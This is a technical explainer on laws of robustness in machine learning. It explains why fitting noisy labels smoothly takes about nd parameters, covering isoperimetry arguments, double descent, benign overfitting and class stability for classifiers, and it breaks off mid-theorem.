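# Does Robust Classification Require Overparameterised Models, and Does the Extra Size Harm Generalisation?

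## What is claimed, and the terms it uses

A classifier is a function that maps an input, such as an image represented as a list of numbers, to one of a fixed set of labels. In machine learning, people build one by adjusting the parameters of a flexible model, usually a neural network (whose parameters include its weights), until its outputs match the known labels of a set of examples. A classifier is robust if it still gives the right label after someone alters the input slightly. Ordinary neural networks mostly fail at this, and one proposed explanation is that they are too small, because fitting the examples robustly may take many more parameters than just fitting them.

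Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ is the number of values in each input, and $p$ is the number of parameters. Matching $n$ labels is like solving $n$ equations, which typically takes about $n$ unknowns, so a model with $p \approx n$ should be able to do it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that, for a broad class of models and data, fitting noisy labels with a smooth function takes about $nd$ parameters. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) reached a matching conclusion for classifiers in *The Price of Robustness*. They found that if a classifier with $p \approx n$ fits its noisy training data, typical inputs must lie close to a point where the label changes, and that avoiding this takes $p$ of order $nd$.

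For a dataset of $n = 1{,}000$ examples with $d = 100$ values each, a model is overparameterised if its parameter count $p$ exceeds 1,000, so 1,500 parameters is enough. The claim about robust fitting is that it requires roughly $nd = 100{,}000$. "Robust classification requires overparameterised models" can therefore be a quite weak claim (a bit more than one parameter per example) or a very strong one (one per example per input dimension), and evidence for the weak claim often doesn't support the strong one.

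### Fitting, noise and the generalisation gap

The training error of a classifier $f$ is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its test error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong, which in practice people estimate on examples they kept out of training:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq y_i], \qquad R(f) = \Pr[f(x) \neq y].$$

The generalisation gap is the difference, $R(f) - \hat R(f)$.

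Now suppose that whoever labelled the 1,000 examples got 100 of them wrong at random, and would mislabel new examples at the same rate. No function of the input can predict these mistakes, so even the best possible classifier disagrees with 10% of new labels (the noise level). A model interpolates when its training error is zero or almost zero, which here means that it reproduces the 100 mistakes too. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the training error is then 0 and the test error is at least 0.10, so the gap between them is at least 0.10 no matter how much data is added.

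This makes the gap a poor measure of harm. A classifier that ignores the mistakes might have 10% training error and 11% test error, while one that reproduces them might have 0% and 11%. Their gaps are 1 and 11 percentage points, but they do equally well on new data.

Bubeck and Sellke measure error by the squared difference between the model's output and the label, with labels between $-1$ and $+1$. The noise level is $\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x)]$, which is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ for the example if its labels are $\pm 1$. Their theorem applies once the training error is clearly below this level, even if it isn't zero. The theorem needs noise because, with clean labels, a small model might be able to represent a smooth function that is correct, and then no lower bound on size could hold.

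Interpolation alone requires relatively few weights. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights that can fit any labels on $n$ inputs. For the small dataset that is 2,100 weights, and the dispute is about the gap between 2,100 and 100,000.

### What robustness means

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. An adversarial perturbation of radius $r$ is a change $\delta$ to the input with

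$$\|\delta\| \le r \quad \text{and} \quad f(x + \delta) \neq y.$$

The size $\|\delta\|$ can be ordinary Euclidean length or the largest change to any single value. The $nd$ theorems use Euclidean length and many experiments use the largest change, which is one reason to be careful when comparing their numbers.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect of such small changes to the largely linear behaviour of networks, and a linear calculation gives the right order of magnitude. If the sign of a score $w \cdot x$ decides the label and $w$ points in a random direction, the score typically has size about $\|w\|\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. Moving $x$ a distance $t$ directly against $w$ changes the score by $t\|w\|$, so $t \approx \|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ flips the label. With $d = 100$, that is a tenth of the input's length. For a colour image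 of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, it is under 2%. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that adversarial examples exist at a distance of this order in convolutional networks (the usual kind for images) with random weights, so the weakness exists before training.

The margin of a classifier at $x$ is the distance to the nearest input that it labels differently:

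$$h_f(x) = \inf\{\|x - z\| : f(z) \neq f(x)\}.$$

If the label at $x$ is right, no perturbation smaller than the margin can make it wrong. Margins are hard to compute, so theorists often work with the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves:

$$L(g) = \sup_{x \neq x'} \frac{|g(x) - g(x')|}{\|x - x'\|}.$$

Theorems about smooth fitting give lower bounds on this quantity. The newest, by Shmalo (2026) in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, covers two-layer networks with weights of any size. Dividing the size of a classifier's score by this quantity gives a lower bound on the margin. For example, suppose a classifier takes the sign of a score $g$, with $g(x) = 0.5$ and $L(g) = 2$. The score cannot reach zero at any point closer to $x$ than $0.5/2 = 0.25$, so the margin at $x$ is at least 0.25.

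A small Lipschitz constant is uninformative by itself for a classifier. As von Berg and colleagues stress, dividing $g$ by 1,000 also divides $L(g)$ by 1,000 without changing any label. Squared error prevents this rescaling by requiring the score to be near $+1$ or $-1$ on the training points. A classifier that only has to get the sign right can still be rescaled, so classification needs its own theorems.

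Robust accuracy is the share of new inputs that a classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation:

$$\Pr\big[f(x + \delta) = y \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\| \le r\big].$$

Robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary ("clean") accuracy. Nobody can try every $\delta$, so researchers run attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. A better attack might cause more errors, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark, runs the same ensemble of attacks on every model because researchers' own evaluations often overestimate robustness.

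The standard way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \ell(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\ell$ for the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. The inner maximum is the attack. Starting near $x$, the algorithm takes several small steps that raise the loss, returning to within radius $r$ whenever a step leads outside it. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the inputs that the attack produced. Mądry and colleagues also found that networks needed much more capacity for this than for clean classification, an early experimental hint of the claim about size.

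### Why extra parameters looked dangerous

On the classical view, extra parameters are a liability. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, derives a bound on how far a fitted network's error can exceed the best achievable. Without constants and logarithms it is roughly

$$\sqrt{p/n} + p^{-s},$$

with $s > 0$ depending on how smooth the true pattern is. The second term is the cost of a model too simple to express the pattern (underfitting). The first is the cost of a model flexible enough to follow accidents of the sample (overfitting). Their sum is U-shaped in $p$, and the classical advice is to look for the bottom of the U. With $n = 1{,}000$ the first term is about 0.1 at $p = 10$ and about 10 at $p = 100{,}000$. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so by then the bound has no content. The textbook is careful here: an upper bound that becomes useless does not prove that large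 models fail. Classical theory has lower bounds as well, but they are worst-case results. For any learning method some data distribution will defeat it, which leaves open how the method does on photographs.

Practitioners had in any case moved to large models. Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, after replacing the training labels with random ones. A network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% training accuracy and 9.78% test accuracy, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels, without data augmentation or weight decay (two usual precautions against overfitting), the same network again fitted the training set perfectly and classified 85.75% of test images correctly. Its capacity to memorise arbitrary labels therefore did little damage to generalisation when the labels were true.

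Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed a curve, called double descent, that covers both regimes. As $p$ grows, test error first falls and then rises, as in the classical U. It peaks at the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit every training label, and then falls again, often below the bottom of the U. For a model with one output, the threshold is near $p = n$, or 1,000 in the small example. With ten classes and ten outputs, it is nearer 10,000. A model can therefore be overparameterised in the sense of $p > n$ and still on the classical side of the peak.

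They suggest that the mechanism depends on how many functions fit the data. At the threshold, hardly any function in the class fits all the data, and the one that does has to bend sharply to pass through the noise. Well beyond the threshold, many functions fit, and common training methods tend to pick one with small weights, which is usually smoother. In one illustration, Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points on a line with 40 random features and then with 4,000. Both curves passed through every point, but the larger model's curve was smoother, and the (rescaled) size of its coefficients was about 159, compared with about 695 for the smaller model.

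*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that double descent means the U-shaped curve of test error against model size is incomplete, not that larger models always generalise better. The peak in test error does not always appear, either. In the experiments of *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020), test error most often just fell as networks grew, and the peak appeared when the experimenters added label noise.

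Benign overfitting is a stronger property, in which the model fits noisy labels exactly and its test error still comes close to the lowest achievable. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for the smallest-weight solution of a linear problem. The number of directions in the data that hardly matter for prediction must be much larger than the number of examples, so that the noise can spread thinly across those directions. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, distinguish benign overfitting from tempered overfitting, where fitting the noise clearly reduces accuracy but the prediction stays roughly right, and from catastrophic overfitting, where the prediction is wrong almost everywhere. The type of overfitting depends on the data and on the measure of size that the solution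 minimises. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that Gaussian and non-Gaussian data can give very different results.

Double descent describes the shape of the test error curve, not its final level, so test error can descend twice and still end too far above the noise level to count as benign overfitting. Both terms are defined by clean test error, which is measured without an adversary. A function that is correct everywhere except in narrow spikes around the mislabelled training points overfits benignly, but a small change to an input near a spike can change the function's prediction.

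### Three questions that people run together

Is size necessary, in the sense that every model that fits noisy data robustly has roughly $nd$ parameters? If so, no smaller model can fit such data robustly, however it is trained.

*Is size sufficient?* Sufficiency could mean only that a robust fit with $nd$ parameters exists, or also that training finds one. Von Berg and colleagues list sufficiency for classifiers as an open problem.

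*Does size raise test error?* This question has to be asked separately for clean error and robust error, because extra parameters could raise one without changing the other.

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. Robustness might require $nd$ parameters, and those parameters might still reduce accuracy. The questions are easy to confuse. For example, von Berg and colleagues prove a theorem about fitting the training data with large margins, but write in their discussion that overparameterisation is "necessary for generalization".

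A further distinction, between robustness at the training points and robustness at new ones, applies to all three. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that stores every training input with its label, which takes $n(d+1) = 101{,}000$ numbers in the small example, and places a smooth bump of the right sign on each input. If the inputs are random points on a sphere, they lie far apart, and the function fits all of them robustly. A new input almost certainly falls under no bump, so the function equals zero there and gives no prediction.

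More, Das and colleagues (2026) quantify the separation in *Does Order Matter*. If a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits the noisy labels exactly, its squared error under the worst perturbation of radius $r$ is at most $L^2r^2$ on the training set and at least $\sigma^2$ on new data. With $L = 2$, $r = 0.1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.36$, these bounds are 0.04 and 0.36. As with clean error, the gap comes from memorising noise and does not show that a smaller model would do better. But robust test error can also rise while robust training error falls, which is called robust overfitting in adversarial training.

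Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. A proof can rule out every model of a given type, as long as the data meet its assumptions. A construction like the sum of bumps shows that some number of parameters is enough for a fit to exist. It doesn't show whether training would find that fit. A solvable model is a learning problem simple enough to have a formula for its test error. The formula gives the exact effect of extra parameters, but real networks may behave differently. Controlled experiments vary the size of real networks and hold the rest fixed. They can show that size helped or hurt on the datasets tried, but a small network that failed to become robust may only have needed better training. Comparisons of published models include the largest models, but these have usually also had more data and longer training, so the effect of size alone is hard to isolate.

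## Proofs for smooth functions: why fitting noise smoothly takes about nd parameters

### The conjecture for two-layer networks

The claim first took a precise form as a conjecture about two-layer networks, which compute

$$f(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} a_\ell\, \psi(w_\ell \cdot x + b_\ell).$$

Each of the $k$ terms is a neuron, and $\psi$ is a fixed function called the activation, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(t, 0)$. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, took $n$ random inputs from the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions and labelled each one $+1$ or $-1$ by a coin toss, so the labels are pure noise. They conjectured that, with high probability, every such network that fits all the labels has

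$$L \ge c\,\sqrt{n/k}$$

for some constant $c$. Here $k$ counts neurons. Each neuron has about $d$ weights, so $p \approx kd$, and $\sqrt{n/k}$ is the same thing as $\sqrt{nd/p}$. Memorising the labels takes only about $n/d$ neurons, or $p \approx n$. A network of that size would need $L$ of order $\sqrt{d}$. Keeping $L$ bounded as $d$ grows would take about one neuron per example, or $p \approx nd$.

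One neuron per example is enough to fit the data smoothly. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly perpendicular, so the neuron $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i \cdot x - 0.9)$ equals 1 at $x_i$ and 0 at every other training input. The sum of $n$ such neurons, each with the sign of its label, fits all the labels with $L \le 10$. If the conjecture is true, any much smaller two-layer network that fits the data must be considerably less smooth.

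Bubeck and colleagues proved special cases (for example, when $n$ is close to $d$) and ran a small experiment. They trained networks on 10,000 random labels, with $d$ ranging from 10 to 5,000, and recorded the largest gradient at 1,000 random points. With $k = n$ it stayed roughly constant as $d$ grew, and with $k = 10n/d$ it grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. These results match the conjecture but are weak evidence for a lower bound, because training might have missed a smoother small network.

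### The theorem and its proof

Bubeck and Sellke proved a bound of the same form for a much broader range of models. Suppose that the labels lie between $-1$ and $+1$ with noise level $\sigma^2 > 0$, and that a model's mean squared training error is at most $\sigma^2 - \epsilon$. Then, under conditions on the data and the weights, and up to constants and logarithms,

$$L \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

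With high probability this holds for every setting of the parameters at once, so no training method or regulariser can produce an exception.

The proof is simplest for coin-toss labels and an exact fit. It starts from a single function $f$, chosen before anyone sees the data, and bounds the probability that $f$ happens to fit. The main tool is isoperimetry, a property of the distribution of inputs. A distribution satisfies $c$-isoperimetry if every bounded function with Lipschitz constant $L$ obeys

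$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\,\big] \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right).$$

A smooth function of a high-dimensional input is therefore almost constant. With $d = 100$, $c = 1$ and $L = 1$, the output is typically within about 0.1 of its mean, and the probability that it differs from the mean by at least 1 is at most $2e^{-50}$.

To fit the labels, $f$ must equal $+1$ on about half of the inputs and $-1$ on the rest. Its mean is at least 1 away from one of these values, so about half of the inputs must land where $f$ is far from its mean. Each does so with probability around $\exp(-d/L^2)$, ignoring constants. The inputs are independent, so the probability that $f$ fits all of them is around $\exp(-nd/L^2)$.

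A model class contains many functions, and one of them might get lucky. If there are $N$ of them, the probability that at least one fits is no more than $N$ times the probability for a single one, which comes to about

$$e^{\log N \,-\, nd/L^2}.$$

A class with $p$ adjustable parameters is infinite, but a fine grid over the parameter values contains a close approximation to every function in the class. The number $N$ of grid points is exponential in $p$, so $\log N$ is about $p$, up to a logarithmic factor. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless $p \gtrsim nd/L^2$, which rearranges to $L \gtrsim \sqrt{nd/p}$.

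Take $n = 10{,}000$ and $d = 100$, so that $nd = 1{,}000{,}000$, and again ignore constants. With $p = 10{,}000$, there are about $e^{10{,}000}$ functions to try. If every function has $L = 5$, each fits with probability about $e^{-40{,}000}$, and the probability that any of them fits is at most $e^{-30{,}000}$. The two exponents cancel only when $L$ reaches 10. With $p = 1{,}000{,}000$, they cancel at $L = 1$.

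For an approximate fit, let $z_i = y_i - \mathbb{E}[y \mid x_i]$ be the noise in each label. Suppose a function's training error is $\epsilon$ below the noise level. Expanding the squared error shows that, except on rare datasets, the product of the function's output and the noise must average at least $\epsilon/4$ over the training examples. But a smooth function fixed in advance is nearly constant, and the noise averages out to almost zero, so this average is usually tiny. The function's fluctuations around its mean contribute only about $L/\sqrt{nd}$. The count over the grid then works as before.

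The constants that this argument ignores are large. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, gives a version with explicit ones:

$$L \ge \frac{\epsilon}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{cQ}},$$

where $Q$ is $p$ times a logarithmic factor, plus a small term for the confidence level. With $n = 10{,}000$, $d = 100$ and $p = 10{,}000$, the right-hand side is at most 0.02 when $c = 1$. Any function that takes both values $+1$ and $-1$ on the unit sphere has $L \ge 1$ anyway, since no two points are more than 2 apart. To guarantee more than that with $p = n$, the inequality would need $d$ above 260,000. So the theorem establishes how $L$ must scale with $n$, $d$ and $p$, while the figures of 10 and 1 are only illustrations of that scaling. The true constants are probably much better than the proved ones, but nobody should read an exact parameter count off this theorem.

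### Label noise

The factor $\epsilon/\sigma$ is easy to overlook, and it matters a lot for fairly clean datasets. For an exact fit $\epsilon = \sigma^2$, so the requirement becomes

$$p \gtrsim \sigma^2\,\frac{nd}{L^2}.$$

If 10% of binary labels are wrong at random, $\sigma^2 = 0.36$, and for $L = 1$ the example needs about 360,000 parameters. If 1% are wrong, $\sigma^2 \approx 0.04$ and it needs about 40,000. For a small error rate $q$, $\sigma^2$ is roughly $4q$, so the requirement grows with the number of wrong labels times $d$. It scales as $nd$ only when a constant fraction of the labels is wrong.

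The theorem also applies only to models that fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that ending training when the training error reaches the noise level could avoid its conclusion. They believe that some version of the law might hold without noise. A proof would have to account for how learning algorithms behave, as well as which functions a class contains.

### Isoperimetry

Isoperimetry holds for high-dimensional Gaussians and for uniform distributions on spheres and cubes. It also holds after some changes to these distributions, such as adding a small independent vector to a Gaussian. It fails for two distant clusters, because a function that equals $+1$ on one cluster and $-1$ on the other can be very smooth but far from its mean everywhere.

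Real images plausibly form clusters, so Bubeck and Sellke allow mixtures in which each component satisfies isoperimetry. The function may have a different mean on each component. Within a component it is still almost constant, so it still can't follow the noise from one example to the next. The price is a limit on the number of components $m$, which must satisfy

$$10^4\, m \log(8m/\delta) \le n\epsilon^2,$$

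where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. With ten components, 10% wrong labels, an exact fit and $\delta = 0.05$, this asks for about 5.7 million examples, which is again mostly due to loose constants.

Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, found that the mixture argument also implicitly assumes that the component an input came from gives no information about the label beyond what the input itself gives. Without this condition, the noise may not average to zero within a component. The condition holds automatically when the components don't overlap, because the input then determines the component.

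The factor $d$ also comes from isoperimetry. Any function with values between $-1$ and $+1$ obeys a weaker concentration bound even without isoperimetry. Von Berg and colleagues point out that isoperimetry improves on this bound only while $L < \sqrt{d/c}$. In the example, this means $L < 10$, and the law gives $L = 10$ when $p = n$. The whole increase from $n$ parameters to $nd$ therefore depends on isoperimetry.

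Real data may have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Peter allows for this by assuming only exponential concentration, in which the $t^2$ in the exponent becomes a $t$. Many more distributions satisfy this assumption, including inputs whose coordinates follow independent Laplace distributions. He recovers the same bound when $Q \le 61n$. For larger models his bound weakens to order $n\sqrt{d}/Q$, so the proved requirement for $L \approx 1$ is nearer $n\sqrt{d}$ parameters than $nd$. In the example that is 100,000 instead of 1,000,000. The weakening is real for at least one distribution, because he constructs a class of functions that achieves the lower value of $L$. But his construction needs $Q$ to be more than about 270 million times $n$, so we can learn little from it about models of ordinary size.

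If the inputs lie on a curved surface of lower dimension inside the space of all images, the theorem can hold with the surface's dimension in place of $d$, provided the surface has enough positive curvature. Bubeck and Sellke hope that a similar effective dimension works for real data. They rely on one when they compare the law with experiments on the MNIST digits and when they predict that robust ImageNet models need at least $10^{10}$ parameters, but the theorem doesn't establish that it works for either dataset.

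### Bounded weights and depth

The step from $p$ parameters to about $e^p$ functions assumes that the parameters have limited size. More exactly, the theorem contains the factor

$$p \log(1 + 60WJ/\epsilon),$$

where $W$ is the diameter of the set of allowed parameters and $J$ is the largest rate at which the output can change as the parameters move. If $W$ and $J$ are polynomial in $n$ and $d$, the logarithm is small.

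Without such a limit the law is false, and Bubeck and Sellke give a counterexample with a single parameter $a$. They list enough smooth functions that every smooth function on the data is close to one in the list. Each whole number $a$ selects the function at that position, and values in between blend neighbouring functions. This class has $p = 1$ and can fit any labels that a smooth function can fit, because the digits of one enormous number hold the information normally spread over many weights. They also build a three-layer network in the same way, with a very strange activation and a parameter that ranges up to $2^{2^d}$.

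This loophole doesn't exist for networks on actual computers. A network that stores each weight in 32 bits has at most $2^{32p}$ possible settings, so $\log N$ is at most about $22p$ however large the weights are, and the finite version of the argument applies directly.

The original conjecture put no limit on the weights, so the theorem left it open. Shmalo has since proved it, up to one logarithmic factor, for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations. His proof counts the functions a network can compute rather than its weight settings. Each ReLU neuron puts a kink in the function along a hyperplane. Once neurons that share a hyperplane are merged, no other neuron has a kink that could cancel it at a typical point of that hyperplane. The slope jumps there, by at most $2L$ if the function has Lipschitz constant $L$. This bounds every remaining coefficient in terms of $L$, however large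 the original weights were. Redundant neurons don't affect the bound, which depends on the number of distinct kinks. Smooth activations have no kinks, and for them the conjecture remains open at most widths.

Depth enters through $J$, which can grow exponentially with the number of layers $D$. Its logarithm then grows in proportion to $D$, and the bound becomes

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{Dp}}.$$

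Taken literally, the result implies that a network with 100 layers would need only a hundredth as many parameters as a shallow one, but the proof may just be loose. Multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input gives an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant $L$. If this product is polynomial in $n$ and $d$, the number of parameters required barely depends on depth. For a deep network to need fewer parameters by the full factor of $D$, the product would have to be exponentially larger than $L$ itself, and Bubeck and Sellke know of no such network.

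### Why distillation does not escape the bound

Engineers often train a large network and then compress it. In distillation, they train a small network to imitate the large one. In pruning, they delete most of the large network's weights. Either method might seem to offer a small, robust model, with the large one needed only during training.

The bound applies to every function in the small class, though, however it was trained. In the example, a small network with a fixed architecture and 10,000 parameters must have $L$ of order 10, whether it learned from the labels or from a much larger and smoother network.

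Pruning is slightly different, because the choice of which weights to keep can depend on the data. There are at most $p^s$ ways to keep $s$ weights out of $p$, so this freedom adds at most $s \log p$ to $\log N$. Keeping 10,000 weights out of 1,000,000 gives $s\log p \approx 138{,}000$. Adding this to the original 10,000 raises $\log N$ to about 148,000 and reduces the lower bound on $L$ from 10 to about 2.6. Because the added term grows only logarithmically with $p$, the large network would have to be exponentially large for the bound to disappear. Peter reports that Kumar, Luo and Sellke refined this count in 2024, using the amount of information that the choice of surviving weights carries about the data.

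### A matching construction

The bumps described earlier, one around each stored training input, show that the theorem can't be much improved in general. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always at least 1 apart if $n$ is at most polynomial in $d$. Bumps of radius 1/2 then don't overlap, and each can rise from 0 to 1 with a slope of 2. Together they fit the data exactly with constant $L$ and $n(d+1)$ parameters, which is the number the law requires up to constants and logarithms.

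Bubeck and Sellke extend this to smaller models by first projecting the inputs onto a fixed subspace of dimension $\tilde d = p/n$. Storing the projected inputs takes about $n\tilde d = p$ numbers. Projection shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about $\sqrt{\tilde d/d}$, so the bumps have to be narrower and steeper, and

$$L \approx \sqrt{d/\tilde d} = \sqrt{nd/p}.$$

With $p = 100{,}000$ in the example, the subspace has 10 dimensions and $L$ is around 3.2, the same as the lower bound if we ignore constants. This works as long as $\tilde d$ is at least of order $\log n$, since otherwise some of the projected points come too close together.

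The construction also shows why the effective dimension is the relevant one. Suppose all the inputs lie in a known 20-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space. The bumps then need about $20n$ numbers instead of $100n$, so a lower bound of $100n$ can't hold for such data.

The bumps show that the bound is tight for parametrised functions in general. A particular architecture could still need more than $nd$ parameters, or might be unable to achieve the trade-off at intermediate sizes. For two-layer ReLU networks, we know most about large networks, where Shmalo gives one with $2n$ neurons that fits well-separated inputs on the sphere with $L < 5$. With $k$ neurons, for $k$ between $n/d$ and $n$, the general construction of Bubeck and colleagues achieves only $L$ of order $n/k$, up to a logarithm. With a tenth as many neurons as examples, that is about 10, while the conjectured optimum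 is about 3.2, and nobody has closed this gap.

### Bounds that do without isoperimetry

Two other papers derive laws of robustness without using isoperimetry. Both results are correct, but they have much less content than their formulas suggest.

Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, work with the Rademacher complexity of a model class, which measures how well the best function in the class can correlate with random signs, on average. They prove that a function that fits random labels has $L$ at least of order one over this complexity (after a normalisation for the size of the inputs). For two-layer networks whose output weights have norm at most $A$ and whose neurons each have weights of norm at most $B$, this gives

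$$L \ge \frac{c}{AB}\sqrt{\frac{n}{k}}.$$

They present this as a proof of the conjecture for bounded weights, but $A$ and $B$ can't stay fixed while $n/k$ grows. If a class usually contains a function that fits coin-toss labels, then its functions correlate strongly with random signs, so its Rademacher complexity is of constant order and the lower bound on $L$ is a constant. In the formula, fitting the labels forces $AB$ to be at least of order $\sqrt{n/k}$, which cancels the other factor. Their result for deeper networks, that a constant $L$ requires at least about $\log n$ layers when each layer has bounded weights, has the same limitation. Bubeck and Sellke avoid the problem by counting only the smooth functions in the class, whose ability to correlate with noise shrinks as $d$ grows.

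Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allow any distribution of inputs in a ball of radius 1. They replace isoperimetry with a concentration bound that holds for every bounded distribution but lacks the factor $d$. The rest of the argument goes through as before and gives

$$L \gtrsim \epsilon\sqrt{n/p}.$$

They suggest from this that $p \approx n$ may be enough for a robust fit on general data. A weaker lower bound can't show that, since it only means this method of proof rules out less. The bound is also nearly trivial. As Peter notes, Wu and colleagues themselves showed that fitting below the noise level at all takes $p$ of order $n\epsilon^2$, up to logarithms. Putting $p = n\epsilon^2$ into their bound gives $L \gtrsim 1$, and a larger $p$ gives even less. They also read the $k$ in $\sqrt{n/k}$ as the number of parameters when it is the number of neurons,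 so their claims to have confirmed the two-layer conjecture and to have a tight bound don't hold.

Their second theorem is more informative. For every function that fits noisy labels, whatever its number of parameters,

$$L \gtrsim \epsilon\, n^{1/d}.$$

The reason is that a ball in $d$ dimensions has room for only so many well-separated points. Among $n$ points, many will have a neighbour at a distance of order $n^{-1/d}$, and where neighbours have different noisy labels, the function must change quickly. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $d = 100$, the factor $n^{1/d}$ is 1.1, so crowding is irrelevant. With $d = 4$ it is 10, and adding parameters cannot bring $L$ down to order 1 as the dataset grows. An effective dimension far below the number of pixels therefore reduces the number of parameters that a smooth fit requires, but if it is low enough, it also makes a smooth fit impossible for a model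 of any size.

### Losses used for classification

All of the bounds so far use squared error, and people usually train classifiers with cross-entropy, which penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. Das and colleagues extended the $\sqrt{nd/p}$ law to a family that includes both, the Bregman losses. For a convex function $\phi$, the loss is

$$D_\phi(y, \hat y) = \phi(y) - \phi(\hat y) - \langle \nabla\phi(\hat y),\, y - \hat y\rangle.$$

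For these losses, the best possible prediction is the average label given the input, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$, as the original proof requires. The training loss then splits into a part that measures the distance from this prediction, a part for the noise, and terms that average to zero. Only one of the zero-average terms involves the model's output at individual inputs, and isoperimetry controls it as before.

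For cross-entropy, the noise level is the conditional entropy of the label given the input. With two classes and 10% of labels wrong at random, this is about 0.33 (using natural logarithms), and the law applies once the average training loss is clearly below that value. The law also requires every label to have at least some fixed probability $\alpha > 0$ at every input. Random mislabelling across all classes satisfies this condition, but the condition fails if some pictures could never be labelled "truck", even by mistake. The proved bound weakens in proportion to the number of classes.

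This result covers the loss that classifiers use, but it bounds the Lipschitz constant of their scores, and a large Lipschitz constant need not mean small margins. A model that fits below the entropy cannot shrink its scores towards zero, but it can multiply them all by ten, which raises $L$ without moving any decision boundary. The Lipschitz constant also measures only the steepest slope anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can interpolate noisy labels while its average squared gradient is exponentially small, with all the steep parts where new inputs almost never fall. To describe how far typical inputs lie from a change of label, we need a different measure of robustness, such as the class stability that von Berg and colleagues use, which is defined even for classifiers whose output jumps from one label to another.

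## Proofs for classifiers: distance to the decision boundary in place of smoothness

### Measuring robustness when the output jumps

A classifier outputs labels, which can't change gradually. If two inputs get different labels, the label changes within an arbitrarily short step somewhere on the line between them, so the rate of change there is infinite. Every classifier that uses more than one label on a connected set of inputs therefore has $L = \infty$, whether its decision boundary is simple or passes close to every input.

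One possible fix is to measure $L$ only between inputs that occur, assuming a gap between the classes. Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, give two reasons why this works badly. $L$ is $1/w$ when the labels are 0 and 1 and the gap has width $w$. More data will usually include closer pairs of inputs from different classes, so $L$ grows even if the classifier stays the same. Renaming label 1 as 1,000 also multiplies $L$ by 1,000, although the classification problem is the same. Using the classifier's score instead of its label removes the jump, but rescaling the score still changes $L$.

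Liu and Hansen propose measuring how far inputs lie from the nearest change of label. Von Berg and colleagues average this distance over the data distribution and call the result class stability:

$$S(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[h_f(x)\big],$$

where $h_f(x)$ is the margin at $x$. For inputs spread evenly over the interval from $-1$ to $1$, a classifier that takes the sign of $x$ has $S = 0.5$. If it gives the opposite label at every irrational number, then $S = 0$, because every input has differently labelled points arbitrarily close to it. Both classifiers have $L = \infty$, so $S$ separates two cases that $L$ can't. Rescaling a score or renaming a label leaves $S$ unchanged.

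This definition doesn't use the true labels. A classifier that gives every input the same label has no decision boundary, so its margins are infinite no matter how often it is wrong. Class stability is therefore informative only alongside a measure of fit, and the theorems below combine it with training error.

It wasn't obvious that $S$ would obey a law of robustness. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the Barron norm, another measure of smoothness for two-layer networks, has no trade-off with size, because a single network can have both the smallest possible norm and the smallest possible number of neurons. They left open the question of which measures of smoothness do trade off against size.

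### The theorem for finite classes

Von Berg and colleagues start with a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ of two-label classifiers and set $p = \log|\mathcal{F}|$, because a grid over $p$ parameters has about $e^p$ points. They assume that $p \ge n$, that the inputs satisfy $c$-isoperimetry, and that every classifier in the class has class stability above $S$. Under mild regularity conditions, the Rademacher complexity of the class (how well its best member can match random signs) is then at most

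$$K\max\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt n},\ \frac{1}{S}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{nd}},\ 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{dS^2}{8c}\right)\right\}$$

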